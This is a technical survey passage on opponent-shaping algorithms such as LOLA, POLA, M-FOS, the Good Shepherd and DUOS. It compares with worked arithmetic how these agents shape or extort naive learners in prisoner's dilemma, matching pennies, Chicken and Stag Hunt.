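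$$V_L = -2 + (2c-1)\,q, \qquad V_O = -2 + (2-c)\,q.$$

LOLA's current return falls by $q$ per unit of $c$, because returning cooperation costs it points. Each unit of extra cooperation by the learner is worth $2-c$ to LOLA, and each unit of $c$ raises the learner's gradient by 2. LOLA therefore changes $c$ by

$$\delta\,\big[-q + 2\eta\,(2-c)\big].$$

Suppose $c = 0.5$, $q = 0.4$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.5$. The learner is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so $q$ stays at 0.4 in this update. The table compares LOLA with a player that uses only the naive part of the gradient. Each player keeps its new $c$ for the learner's next step (own arithmetic).

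| | Naive player | LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for $c$ | −0.4 | −0.4 + 1.5 = 1.1 |
| New $c$ | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Return before the learner reacts | −1.38 | −1.44 |
| Learner's next $q$ | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Return after the learner reacts | −1.45 | −1.29 |

LOLA initially scores 0.06 less than the naive player, but one learning step later it scores 0.16 more. If both sides keep updating, the learner cooperates fully after four updates.

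By then LOLA could lower $c$ to just above 0.5 and earn almost −0.5. Instead it keeps raising $c$ toward 1, which amounts to tit-for-tat and earns −1. The learner already cooperates as much as it can, but LOLA's formula still includes a further increase in its cooperation.

Against a fully cooperative learner, LOLA settles at $c = 2 - 1/(2\eta)$ if this value is between 0.5 and 1. With $\eta = 0.4$ it is 0.75, and with $\eta = 1/3$ it is exactly 0.5. If $\eta$ is below 1/3, LOLA lowers $c$ below 0.5 and the learner starts to defect again (own arithmetic). LOLA balances the payoff it gives up now by being generous against the benefit of a single learning step, so the assumed step size determines how generous it becomes. An optimizer that planned for the whole learning run would choose $c$ just above 0.5 for any of these step sizes.

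### The results of 2018

Foerster and colleagues ran LOLA with memory-one policies on the prisoner's dilemma and on matching pennies, where they lowered the discount factor to 0.9. One version computed all derivatives exactly, and the other estimated them from batches of 4,000 episodes. The table gives the results at the end of training, over 50 runs. Average returns in matching pennies were 0 for all pairs, so the last column gives their standard deviation.

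| Players | Gradients | Prisoner's dilemma: tit-for-tat | Prisoner's dilemma: return | Matching pennies: equilibrium play | Matching pennies: spread of returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | Exact | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0.0% | 0.37 |
| Two LOLA players | Exact | 81.0% | −1.06 | 98.8% | 0.02 |
| Two naive learners | Sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 | 13.2% | 0.19 |
| Two LOLA players | Sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 | 93.2% | 0.06 |

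The tit-for-tat figure for naive learners can't mean that a fifth of the pairs cooperated, because their average return would then have been about −1.8 (own arithmetic). The returns are better evidence, and they have been replicated. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exact version for the prisoner's dilemma and got −1.04 for LOLA and −1.98 for naive learners.

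Two LOLA players cooperate because each learns to reward the other's cooperation, as LOLA did when it raised $c$ in the example. In matching pennies, LOLA players keep playing heads and tails about equally often, while naive learners drift toward predictable play, which the other player then exploits.

Foerster and colleagues also paired different algorithms in the prisoner's dilemma. LOLA earned −1.28 against a naive learner, which earned −1.54. Against either type of opponent, LOLA earned more than naive learning did. They then tried a second-order version, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA. It earned −1.17 against LOLA, less than the −1.04 that ordinary LOLA earned against the same opponent. Against a naive learner it earned only −1.46, because it predicted a LOLA update instead of a naive one.

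LOLA played in a round-robin tournament with four older learning algorithms, including two forms of Q-learning. It had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma and finished near the middle in matching pennies. Each pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds.

The largest test used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect red and blue coins on a small grid. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA players took were their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when they had to infer each other's policies from observed actions.

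### LOLA's earnings from a naive learner

Most of these results are for two shapers playing each other, while the theorems are about an optimizer facing a learner. In 2022, Lu and colleagues measured LOLA's average return against a learner over runs of 100 updates.

| Game | LOLA earned | Naive learner earned | Long-run benchmark for LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1.30 | −1.52 | −0.5 |
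| Matching pennies | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Chicken | 0.94 | −0.97 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Lu and colleagues' shaper, M-FOS, came within 0.01 of the benchmark. They suspected that LOLA did worse because it looks only one learning step ahead. If so, one step should be enough when the optimizer only has to commit to a simple strategy, but not when it must first build up cooperation.

The prisoner's dilemma scores fit this explanation. The two returns imply that the learner cooperated in 63% of rounds and LOLA in 55%, with early rounds counting for more. To reach the benchmark, the learner would have to cooperate always and LOLA half the time. LOLA falls 0.80 short, mainly because it didn't get the learner to cooperate often enough. That accounts for 0.75 of the gap, and LOLA's cooperating more than half the time accounts for the other 0.05 (own arithmetic). The averages don't show whether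 the learner cooperated partly in every run or fully in some and hardly at all in others.

Chicken is a weaker test than it looks, because the learner needs little persuading to swerve. Lu and colleagues report that after one update against most random policies, LOLA went straight with high probability. But if both players start with even odds of swerving or going straight, going straight earns the learner 49 points less per round than swerving, because a crash carries a 100-point penalty. The learner's first update therefore pushes it strongly toward swerving, whatever LOLA does later. The two returns imply that the players crashed in only about 0.015% of rounds (own arithmetic). If both players use LOLA, however, they crash most of the time.

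In matching pennies, LOLA only matched the benchmark, while M-FOS exceeded it, earning 0.20 by leading the learner through a cycle. LOLA gradually approached playing heads and tails with equal probability, where neither player can gain from the other. A fixed strategy earns at most 0 in this game, so LOLA's result is what one would expect of a shaper that can commit to a strategy but can't plan a cycle.

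### Convergence and consistency

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, show that LOLA can fail to converge because of behaviour they call "arrogant". Two naive learners would stay at an equilibrium where both players' own gradients are zero. LOLA's update has an extra term that need not be zero there, since it depends on how the learner's policy affects LOLA's return. The update assumes that the learner will give way, so LOLA may leave a stable equilibrium. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) describes this as a failure to preserve stable fixed points.

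Letcher and colleagues compare LOLA with LookAhead, which also predicts the opponent's next step but treats that step as given. Its extra term is

$$\delta\,(\Delta\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\nabla_\phi V_O,$$

which is the part that Foerster and colleagues left out of LOLA. This term vanishes when the learner has stopped moving, so LookAhead stays at the equilibrium (own derivation). Letcher and colleagues prove that LookAhead converges locally to equilibria and avoids strict saddle points in all differentiable games. Their algorithm, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), interpolates between LookAhead and LOLA and keeps these guarantees. They report that it matched or outperformed LOLA in their experiments.

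Converging to a Nash equilibrium isn't always best for the optimizer. In the Up–Down game used earlier to explain the Stackelberg value, the optimizer earns 2 at the only Nash equilibrium and up to 3.5 by committing to a mix. If both players adjust their action probabilities directly, LookAhead's extra term is zero, and the optimizer ends up playing Up and earns 2. LOLA's gradient for the probability of Down is $-1 + 4\eta$ at every point, where $\eta$ is the assumed step size. If $\eta$ is above 1/4, the optimizer moves all the way to Down and earns 3, without stopping at the even mix that would earn 3.5 (own arithmetic).

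*COLA* (2022) addresses a different fault, which is that two LOLA players each wrongly assume the other is a naive learner. COLA trains a neural network to produce a consistent pair of update rules, meaning that each player's update is a correct response to the update the other actually makes. Against a naive learner, LOLA's assumption is correct, so there is no inconsistency to fix. Second-order LOLA's drop from −1.28 to −1.46 suggests that assuming a more sophisticated opponent can be harmful in that case.

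### The same policy in different parameters

LOLA's update also depends on how the players' policies are parameterized. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, gave two neural networks different weights that produced the same policy in the prisoner's dilemma. After a single LOLA update, the two policies were very different. In another test, they kept the table of five cooperation probabilities but changed the coordinates that LOLA adjusts. LOLA then no longer learned tit-for-tat, even though the new coordinates could still represent every policy.

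Their algorithm, POLA, measures the size of a change by its effect on behaviour rather than on parameters. In the version that they call outer POLA, the shaper solves

$$\max_{\phi'} \; \Big[ V_O\big(\phi',\, \theta + \Delta\theta(\phi')\big) - \beta\, D(\pi_\phi, \pi_{\phi'}) \Big]$$

at each update. $D$ is the average difference between the old policy $\pi_\phi$ and the new one $\pi_{\phi'}$ over the five situations of the memory-one game, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\beta$ determines how strongly POLA penalizes large changes. LOLA takes one gradient step at each update, while outer POLA takes many small steps on this objective, recomputing the learner's reaction each time, until the solution stops changing. It still predicts only one step by the learner.

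Zhao and colleagues tested POLA in self-play and against opponents that always defect. With memory-one policies, they counted two players as having found tit-for-tat if they earned more than 80% of the best joint return and each cooperated with probability below 0.65 after the other had defected. LOLA met this criterion reliably with tabular policies but often failed with neural networks, while outer POLA met it with both. The criterion is lenient, because a player that forgives 60% of defections would pass and still make defecting worthwhile for its opponent. In their main setting, the ratio of a cooperator's loss to the other player's gain is the same as in the payoffs used here, so cooperating is worthwhile only if the other player returns cooperation at least 50 percentage points more often than it forgives defection (own arithmetic). Zhao and colleagues call the thresholds somewhat arbitrary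 and also report the full policies.

When players could condition on the whole history of play, POLA players almost always cooperated with each other and defected against an opponent that always defected. LOLA players often learned to defect against everyone. In the Coin Game, POLA players took a larger share of their own coins than LOLA players, and that share fell only slightly when POLA players had to infer the opponent's policy from its actions.

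In its ideal form, POLA makes the same update however either policy is parameterised, provided its objective has a single best solution. It achieves this by assuming that the opponent also limits changes in its behaviour. A naive learner doesn't do this, and its step depends on how its policy is parameterised, as the comparison of probabilities and logits showed. Predicting that step therefore requires knowing the parameterisation. Outer POLA keeps the learner's ordinary gradient step, so it suits a naive learner better.

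### More than one step

*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents a method called Meta-MAPG that looks more than one learning step ahead. During training, the shaper draws an opponent at random, simulates several updates by both players, and adjusts its starting policy to raise the sum of its own returns. Against a real opponent, it starts with the policy it found in training and follows its ordinary gradient.

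Lu and colleagues report that Meta-MAPG could handle only seven updates in the prisoner's dilemma. To cover 100 updates, they built M-MAML, a similar baseline that uses exact gradients. M-MAML optimizes over the whole run, so its scores against naive learners are a useful check on the myopia explanation.

| Game | LOLA, one step ahead | M-MAML, 100 steps ahead | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1.30 | −1.25 | −0.5 |
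| Matching pennies | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Chicken | 0.94 | 0.27 | 1 |

M-MAML's hundredfold longer horizon raised its payoff by 0.05 in the prisoner's dilemma and lowered it by 0.67 in Chicken. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-MAML usually started close to tit-for-tat, and the learner cooperated in about 74% of rounds, more than with LOLA. But M-MAML reciprocated almost all of this cooperation, so it gained little (own arithmetic). After the first episode it could only follow its naive gradient, so it couldn't start generously and become more demanding once the learner cooperated. In Chicken, it couldn't keep a commitment that its gradient worked against. A long horizon therefore helps a shaper little if it can't also plan its later policies.

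*Meta-Value Learning* (2023) trains a model to estimate, for any pair of policies, the discounted total of a player's returns over future updates. At each update, the player follows the gradient of this estimate instead of the gradient of its current return. The model learns from simulated runs by reducing the difference between successive estimates, which avoids differentiating through a long chain of updates. According to Lee and colleagues, the method extorts naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, but it needs both players' parameters and a separately trained model for each game.

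### LOLA and POLA with fitted opponent models

In their 2026 tournament, Lee and colleagues entered versions of LOLA and outer POLA that had no access to the opponent's policy. Both versions fitted a model to the opponent's observed actions, were given both players' payoffs, and assumed that the opponent would take one naive learning step. They played 50 matches of 20 rounds against each opponent, starting from scratch.

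The payoffs differ from those used so far. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An extortioner can approach 4.33 in the long run, because the learner can always secure 1 by defecting. In this version of Chicken, each player gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one goes straight, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. In Stag Hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. The table gives each shaper's average payoff per round against a naive learner, with the learner's payoff in brackets, and the benchmark (own arithmetic).

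| Game | LOLA variant | POLA variant | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2.90 (2.60) | 3.75 (1.26) | 4.33 |
| Matching pennies | −0.02 (0.02) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0 |
| Chicken | 3.18 (2.34) | 3.87 (1.04) | 4 |
| Stag Hunt | 3.74 (3.73) | 3.76 (3.75) | 4 |

To compare the two versions of the prisoner's dilemma, we can express a shaper's gain over mutual defection as a share of the gain the benchmark allows. Lu and colleagues' LOLA, which knew the learner's policy exactly, achieved 47%. The LOLA variant with a fitted model achieved 57% and the POLA variant 83% (own arithmetic). Both variants evidently shaped the learner despite having to infer its policy, though the payoffs and the length of play also differed.

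The POLA result counts against the simple version of the myopia explanation. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA and POLA both looked one learning step ahead and assumed the same step size, but they used the prediction differently. LOLA took a single gradient step after each match, while POLA searched for the best policy that wasn't too far from its current one. Looking one step ahead was therefore enough for most of the benchmark gain, at least against this learner, whose updates were large enough for one step to change its policy considerably.

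Chicken is also harder when the penalty for a crash is smaller. If the opponent is equally likely to swerve or go straight, both actions now earn the learner 2 on average, so its gradient no longer pushes it to swerve at the start. The LOLA variant earned only 0.18 more than it would have from mutual swerving. LOLA's near-perfect score in the 2022 experiments was therefore due in large part to the penalty of 100 for a crash.

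In the prisoner's dilemma, POLA earned much more than LOLA from the naive learner, but against the whole field LOLA came second of nine and POLA fifth. LOLA did better with opponents that would reciprocate, including the tournament's winner, from which it earned 2.76 per round and POLA only 1.48. In self-play, on a scale from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for the best, LOLA scored 0.43 and POLA 0.06. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that POLA players cooperated reliably with each other. Their results describe policies after training, whereas the tournament counts every match from the random start, so POLA may learn to cooperate with itself but need more than 50 matches to do so.

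## Experiments with shapers trained over the opponent's whole learning run

M-FOS, Lu and colleagues' shaper, plans for all 100 of the learner's updates and can choose a new policy after each one. In the prisoner's dilemma it earned almost exactly the long-run limit against no-regret learners, and in matching pennies it earned more than the limit. This gain comes partly from committing to a good policy and partly from changing policy faster than the learner can respond. The Good Shepherd, which keeps one policy for the whole run, and DUOS, which changes its policy gradually, help separate these two sources of gain.

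### How M-FOS learns its plan

Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) treats the learning run as a game in which each move lasts a whole episode. Lu and colleagues call this the meta-game.

| Part of the outer game | What it is in the matrix games |
|---|---|
| State | Both players' policies in the last episode (ten probabilities) |
| Action | The shaper's policy for the next episode (five probabilities) |
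| Reward | The shaper's return from that episode |
| What happens between moves | The learner takes one gradient step |

The learner's next policy depends only on the two policies in the last episode. M-FOS receives both as input, which is enough information to predict the learner's next step. But it isn't given the learner's payoffs, step size or update rule, so it has to learn from many simulated runs how the learner reacts.

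The plan is a small neural network that takes in the ten probabilities and outputs a distribution over the next five. Lu and colleagues trained it with PPO and, separately, with a genetic algorithm. PPO discounted later episodes by a factor of 0.99 per episode, so the last of the 100 counts a little over a third as much as the first. The genetic algorithm evaluates 2,048 networks at a time and makes the next generation from randomly altered copies of the successful ones. Neither method needs derivatives of the learner's updates, so both can handle a run of 100 updates.

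Because runs start from random policies, M-FOS has no control over the first episode, whereas M-MAML chooses its starting policy.

### Scores against the naive learner

Lu and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, and their main results use the better of the two training methods. The table gives results for both methods, with the naive learner's payoff in brackets.

| Game | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with the genetic algorithm | Long-run benchmark |
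|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.51 (−2.14) | −0.745 (−1.69) | −0.5 |
| Matching pennies | 0.20 (−0.20) | 0.13 (−0.13) | 0 |
| Chicken | 0.97 (−1.03) | 0.97 (−1.03) | 1 |

The better result is a reasonable measure of how much an optimizer can earn, but a weaker guide to what a shaper will typically find. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two training methods led to different kinds of play, as the implied cooperation rates show (own arithmetic).

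| | PPO | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 95% | 94% |
| M-FOS cooperates | 40% | 62% |
| M-FOS's cooperation relative to the learner's | 43% | 66% |

The learner cooperated about equally often against both versions of the shaper. To do as well as it would by always defecting, it needs the shaper to return at least half of its cooperation. The version trained with the genetic algorithm returned two thirds, and its average payoffs match those of an extortion strategy with a ratio of about 4. The version trained with PPO returned less than half, so the learner would have done better by always defecting.

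The PPO version's payoff is close to the benchmark because two departures from the theoretical plan nearly cancel. The learner did not cooperate fully, which lowered M-FOS's payoff by 0.08. M-FOS also cooperated less than was needed to give the learner a payoff of −2, which raised its own payoff by 0.07 (own arithmetic).

Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS again in 2026 on the same payoffs and got −0.476 and −0.474 in two runs, while the learner got about −2.17. These scores are slightly above the limit of −0.5 for no-regret learners. In matching pennies, their result depended on the shaper's learning rate. They got only 0.134 with the rate printed in the 2022 paper, and 0.194 with the rate in the released code, which is ten times higher. A shaper's measured payoff is therefore a lower estimate of the most a shaper could get from that learner, since better training might find a better plan.

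In Chicken, M-FOS's payoff is 0.03 below 1. The two players' payoffs add up to −0.06, which corresponds to a crash in about 0.03% of rounds, and these crashes account for the whole shortfall (my arithmetic).

### How M-FOS pushes the learner below −2

Lu and colleagues plotted the payoffs available to the learner at different points in a run. M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat until the learner is cooperative enough. It then alternates between a policy that resembles extortion and one that defects, and the learner's policy oscillates in response.

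Extortion alone can't hold a learner's payoff below −2, so the episodes in which M-FOS defects account for the lower payoffs. In those episodes, a learner that still cooperates earns −3 per round while M-FOS earns 0. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* explains that the learner's gradient step is too small to take it to its best response at once. By the time the learner has started to cooperate less, M-FOS has gone back to rewarding cooperation.

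A simplified learner shows why these two movements don't cancel. Suppose it cooperates with the same probability $q$ in every round and learns by adjusting the logit of $q$. The shaper alternates between always defecting and returning cooperation with probability 0.757. Lu and colleagues gave their learner a step size of 1 on the discounted sum of payoffs, equivalent to a step size of 25 on the per-round scale used here. The players then repeat the following two episodes indefinitely (own arithmetic).

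| Shaper's policy | Learner cooperates | Shaper earns | Learner earns | Learner's next rate of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 97% | −0.06 | −2.97 | 94% |
| Returns 76% of cooperation | 94% | −0.83 | −1.52 | 97% |
| Average | 95% | −0.45 | −2.24 | |

The logit gradient contains the factor $q(1-q)$, which is 0.029 when the learner cooperates 97% of the time and 0.057 when it cooperates 94% of the time. The learner therefore reacts about half as strongly to being exploited as to being rewarded, and a reward about half as large as the loss restores its cooperation. Averaged over the two episodes, the shaper returns only about 37% of the learner's cooperation. With a very small step size, the learner's cooperation would hardly change between episodes, the two factors would be nearly equal, and the shaper's advantage would disappear. This fits the earlier result that a logit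 learner with two actions has low regret only if its steps are small.

The real learner has five probabilities, which gives M-FOS a further advantage. While M-FOS always defects, mutual cooperation never occurs, so the learner's probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation has no effect on its return, and gradient updates leave that probability unchanged. M-FOS can use it again in the next episode.

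In matching pennies, M-FOS leads the learner around a cycle. A learner that adjusts only its probability of playing heads again illustrates how this works (own calculation). The shaper wins a round by matching the learner's choice. The learner's step size is 2.5 on the per-round scale, as in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

| Episode | Learner's probability of heads | Shaper plays | Shaper earns per round |
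|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Heads | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.22 | Tails | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.41 | Tails | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.69 | Heads | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.44 | Tails | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.73 | Heads | 0.46 |

After the sixth episode, the learner is back at even odds and the cycle starts again. In every episode the learner moves away from the side that the shaper has just played, and from the second episode on, the shaper plays the side that the learner has come to favour. The shaper averages 0.29 per round, whereas M-FOS earned 0.20 against a learner that could condition on the previous round.

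*Meta-Value Learning* objects that M-FOS derails its opponents by changing its policy arbitrarily fast, whereas learning is gradual. The description is fair, since the M-FOS network can replace the whole policy after every episode. But the shaper in *Meta-Value Learning* moves by gradient steps and also exploited opponents dynamically in matching pennies, so beating the benchmark in that game does not require sudden jumps.

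### An opponent that responds at once

To see how much of M-FOS's payoff depended on the learner's slowness, Lu and colleagues trained it against an opponent that sees M-FOS's next policy before the episode starts and takes a thousand gradient steps to find its best response. Alternating between extortion and defection is useless against this opponent, because it will already be defecting when the defecting episode begins.

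M-FOS still earned −0.71. Lu and colleagues plotted the two players' payoffs under M-FOS's policy and found a nearly straight line that favours M-FOS, as expected from an extortion strategy. M-FOS's payoff is close to the −0.714 that an extortion ratio of 3 yields against full cooperation (own arithmetic). According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, M-FOS answers defection with defection and usually answers cooperation with cooperation.

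The result roughly divides M-FOS's gain over mutual defection against the naive learner into two parts. Mutual defection gives a payoff of −2. Committing to a policy before the opponent responds raises this to −0.71, a gain of 1.29, and facing an opponent that responds slowly adds the remaining 0.20, for a payoff of −0.51 (own arithmetic). The 0.20 probably understates the most that M-FOS can gain from an opponent's slowness, because a slow learner takes several episodes to become cooperative, which lowers M-FOS's average. A best responder cooperates from the start if the policy makes cooperation worthwhile.

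Against the best responder, M-FOS stayed 0.21 below the benchmark of −0.5. A higher ratio would have brought it closer, but the opponent gains less from cooperating as the ratio rises, so a thousand gradient steps might not have brought it to full cooperation. M-FOS also samples its policy from a distribution during training, and a small random change to a high-ratio policy can make defection the better response. Either effect would favour a moderate ratio.

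This test is the best evidence that M-FOS discovered extortion. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) lists the discovery as an example of a learning algorithm finding a known game-theoretic strategy without being told of it, and notes that theorists had identified extortion only within the previous fifteen years. Against the naive learner, M-FOS does more than extort, since it also defects for whole episodes, which no fixed extortion strategy would do.

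Other shapers have since learned similar policies. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) describes a method that trains a shaper against an approximation of its opponent's best response. One variant, trained without self-play and with exact returns, learned an extortion policy like M-FOS's. When returns were estimated from sampled play, it instead learned a form of tit-for-tat that opens with defection. Meulemans and colleagues trained their own shaper against naive learners and found that the formula for extortion strategies fitted its policies well, but not random ones.

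They also explain why a shaper doesn't get stuck at always defecting, the way two naive learners do. If the shaper sometimes rewards cooperation, the learner's later updates make it more cooperative, which raises the shaper's total reward for the run. The gradient of that total therefore points away from always defecting.

### What the payoffs imply about regret

The learner's payoffs put a lower bound on its average regret in the policy game. In the prisoner's dilemma it earned −2.14 when it could have secured −2, so its average regret was at least 0.14. In matching pennies it earned −0.20 when it could have secured 0, so its average regret was at least 0.20 (own arithmetic). The regret may be higher in both games, because another fixed policy may have done better. Against the version trained with the genetic algorithm in the prisoner's dilemma, the learner earned more than −2, so this method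 gives no positive lower bound.

M-FOS gained less from the learner's regret in the prisoner's dilemma than in matching pennies. If the learner earns $r$ less than the −2 that it could have secured, the payoff equations for the prisoner's dilemma imply

$$u_O \le -0.5 + \frac{r}{2}.$$

A shortfall of 0.14 can therefore raise M-FOS's payoff by at most 0.07, and the learner's incomplete cooperation roughly offset that gain. In matching pennies, the optimizer gains exactly what the learner loses and doesn't need to build up cooperation first. That is why M-FOS clearly exceeded the benchmark there but only equalled it in the prisoner's dilemma.

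Losses of this size over 100 updates don't prove that the learner lacks a no-regret guarantee, because the bound applied earlier to 100 rounds of matching pennies allows an average regret of up to 0.33. The guarantee requires that average to fall as the run gets longer, and in the two simplified examples it wouldn't. The naive learner's step size is fixed, so both cycles can repeat indefinitely, and the learner keeps losing 0.24 or 0.29 per round compared with its secure payoff. A no-regret learner would use smaller steps in a longer run.

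### M-FOS against other algorithms

Against LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma, the two training methods again led to different outcomes. The PPO version earned −1.03 and LOLA −1.02, close to mutual cooperation. The version trained with the genetic algorithm earned −0.73, while LOLA earned −2.09. LOLA can therefore be exploited, even though second-order LOLA gained nothing against it and the PPO version did not learn to exploit it.

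In Chicken, M-FOS scored −0.94 against LOLA, which scored 0.87. M-FOS plays a random policy in the first episode, and LOLA goes straight after its first update, so M-FOS then does best to swerve. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its first policy as well, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5.

Lu and colleagues first paired each M-FOS player with a naive learner, then gradually replaced the naive learner with another M-FOS player. The two M-FOS players reached −1.01 each in the prisoner's dilemma, close to full cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that M-FOS led all its opponents to full cooperation when its goal was the average payoff of both players instead of its own.

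### One fixed policy for the whole run

In the theorems, the optimizer secures its minimum payoff by committing to a strategy that never changes. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest experiment. Its shaper keeps one memory-one policy for an entire run, in which a learner starts from a random policy and takes 50 gradient steps against it. The shaper then adjusts its policy to raise its total return over the run, and repeats this 10,000 times with new learners. One version computes the gradient through all 50 of the learner's steps. The other tries 256 slightly altered policies and moves toward those that earned more, so it doesn't need to know how the learner updates.

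If the run were long enough for the learner to spend nearly all of it at its best response, the shaper's average return would approach the Stackelberg value of the policy game. In a short run, a fixed policy has to be more generous, because the learner learns to cooperate faster against a generous policy.

Suppose a learner starts by cooperating half the time and adjusts this one probability directly, with a step size of 0.1. Over 50 episodes, the best fixed policy of the simple extortion type returns about 64% of the learner's cooperation and earns −0.77. A shaper that can change its policy would earn about −0.58 (own arithmetic) by playing tit-for-tat for five episodes, until the learner cooperates fully, and then returning just over half of the learner's cooperation. This gain of 0.19 comes from being generous only as long as needed, which corresponds to the first phase of M-FOS's play.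 It doesn't come from exploiting a slow response to defection, because the learner never earns less than −2 in any episode.

Balaguer and colleagues tested the Good Shepherd in 12 symmetric games with two actions. They compared it with fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and always defecting, and also with LOLA in the version with exact gradients. It clearly beat all the alternatives in the prisoner's dilemma and matched the best of them in the other 11 games. This pattern is plausible in theory. In a game like Chicken, the best commitment is to a single action, which the comparison already included. In the prisoner's dilemma, the optimizer needs a policy that returns the learner's cooperation only part of the time, and none of the fixed strategies did that.

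Khan and colleagues later measured the Good Shepherd's payoffs against a PPO learner in finite versions of the matrix games.

| Shaper | Prisoner's dilemma: shaper, learner | Matching pennies: shaper, learner |
|---|---|---|
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.8 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the Good Shepherd's payoffs imply that it returned almost 90% of the learner's cooperation, an extortion ratio of only about 1.4 (my calculation). It therefore earned much less than the −0.5 that a commitment can approach in the long run. In matching pennies it earned 0, the most that the theory allows a fixed policy to earn. Khan and colleagues explain that the learner can secure 0 by switching to random play between episodes, and that a shaper with no memory of earlier episodes can't respond to the learner's changes. M-FOS can respond to them, and it earned 0.8.

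The Good Shepherd's gains also carried over to human learners in one setting. Balaguer and colleagues had it divide the proceeds of a common investment pool among four participants to raise the group's welfare. A policy trained on simulated participants did better than standard ways of dividing the money, both in simulation and with 236 groups of people. Because the shaper was meant to benefit the participants, the experiment doesn't show whether people would give in to extortion.

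### DUOS: a learned rule for changing the policy

Lee and colleagues' shaper, Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping (DUOS), changes its policy after every match, but only by limited steps. For each of the five situations in a memory-one policy, a neural network takes in how often the situation came up, how often the opponent cooperated in it, how likely DUOS was to cooperate and how much DUOS earned. The network also retains information from earlier matches. It then raises or lowers the log-odds of cooperating in each situation by at most 1. One such change can raise a probability from 50% to at most 73%, so DUOS can't jump from extortion to defection as M-FOS does.

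Lee and colleagues trained the update rule, a network, on simulated runs of 100 matches. In the first stage, 40% of the training weight went to play against copies of itself, 40% to play against naive learners, and the rest to opponents that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. A second stage added opponents trained to exploit DUOS. The objective averaged DUOS's returns over the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 matches, which rewarded quick gains as well as lasting ones. After training, the rule stayed fixed, but DUOS started every run with a new random policy.

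In the tournament that produced the LOLA and POLA results, Lee and colleagues repeated the 50-match run 128 times for every pair of trained versions. They scored each algorithm by its average payoff per round against all opponents other than itself. They included an existing method only if their implementation reproduced its published results, and they excluded two methods for failing this check.

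The benchmark of 4.33 for the tournament's prisoner's dilemma is what the optimizer earns when the learner always cooperates and the optimizer cooperates in a third of the rounds, which leaves the learner with exactly the 1 that it could secure (own arithmetic):

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 3 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 5 = \tfrac{13}{3} \approx 4.33.$$

The table shows the payoffs of M-FOS and DUOS against the naive learner, with the learner's payoff in brackets. For Chicken and Stag Hunt, DUOS used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma, while M-FOS trained on each game separately.

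| Game | M-FOS | DUOS | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.88 (1.08) | 3.96 (0.90) | 4.33 |
| Matching pennies | 0.47 (−0.47) | 0.19 (−0.19) | 0 |
| Chicken | 3.91 (0.98) | 3.51 (1.74) | 4 |
| Stag Hunt | 3.93 (3.94) | 3.36 (2.49) | 4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS achieved 89% of the gain over mutual defection that the benchmark allows, and M-FOS achieved 86%. POLA, which looks only one step ahead, achieved 83% (own arithmetic), so planning for the whole run brought only a small gain against this learner. The difference was much larger in matching pennies, where POLA earned 0 and both long-horizon shapers beat the benchmark.

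DUOS also came first overall in the prisoner's dilemma tournament, averaging 2.18 per round, although it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. It cooperated in 93.4% of rounds against a copy of itself, so it doesn't exploit every opponent.

### Testing DUOS's final policy on its own

At the start of a run against the naive learner, both players cooperated in about half of the rounds. By the last match, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. DUOS earned 4.39 in that match, more than the benchmark of 4.33. The learner earned about 0.56 (calculated here from the reported rates), less than the 1 it could have secured. Over the whole run the learner averaged 0.90, so its average regret was at least 0.10.

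DUOS might have achieved this by finding a good extortion strategy and keeping it. To test this, Lee and colleagues repeated the runs with the same learners, starting from the same policies, but had DUOS play its final policy unchanged from the first match onward.

| | DUOS changes its policy | DUOS's final policy throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates in the last match | 92.9% | 14.1% |
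| DUOS earns in the last match | 4.39 | 1.37 |
| DUOS earns on average | 3.96 | 1.42 |
| Learner earns on average | 0.90 | 1.15 |

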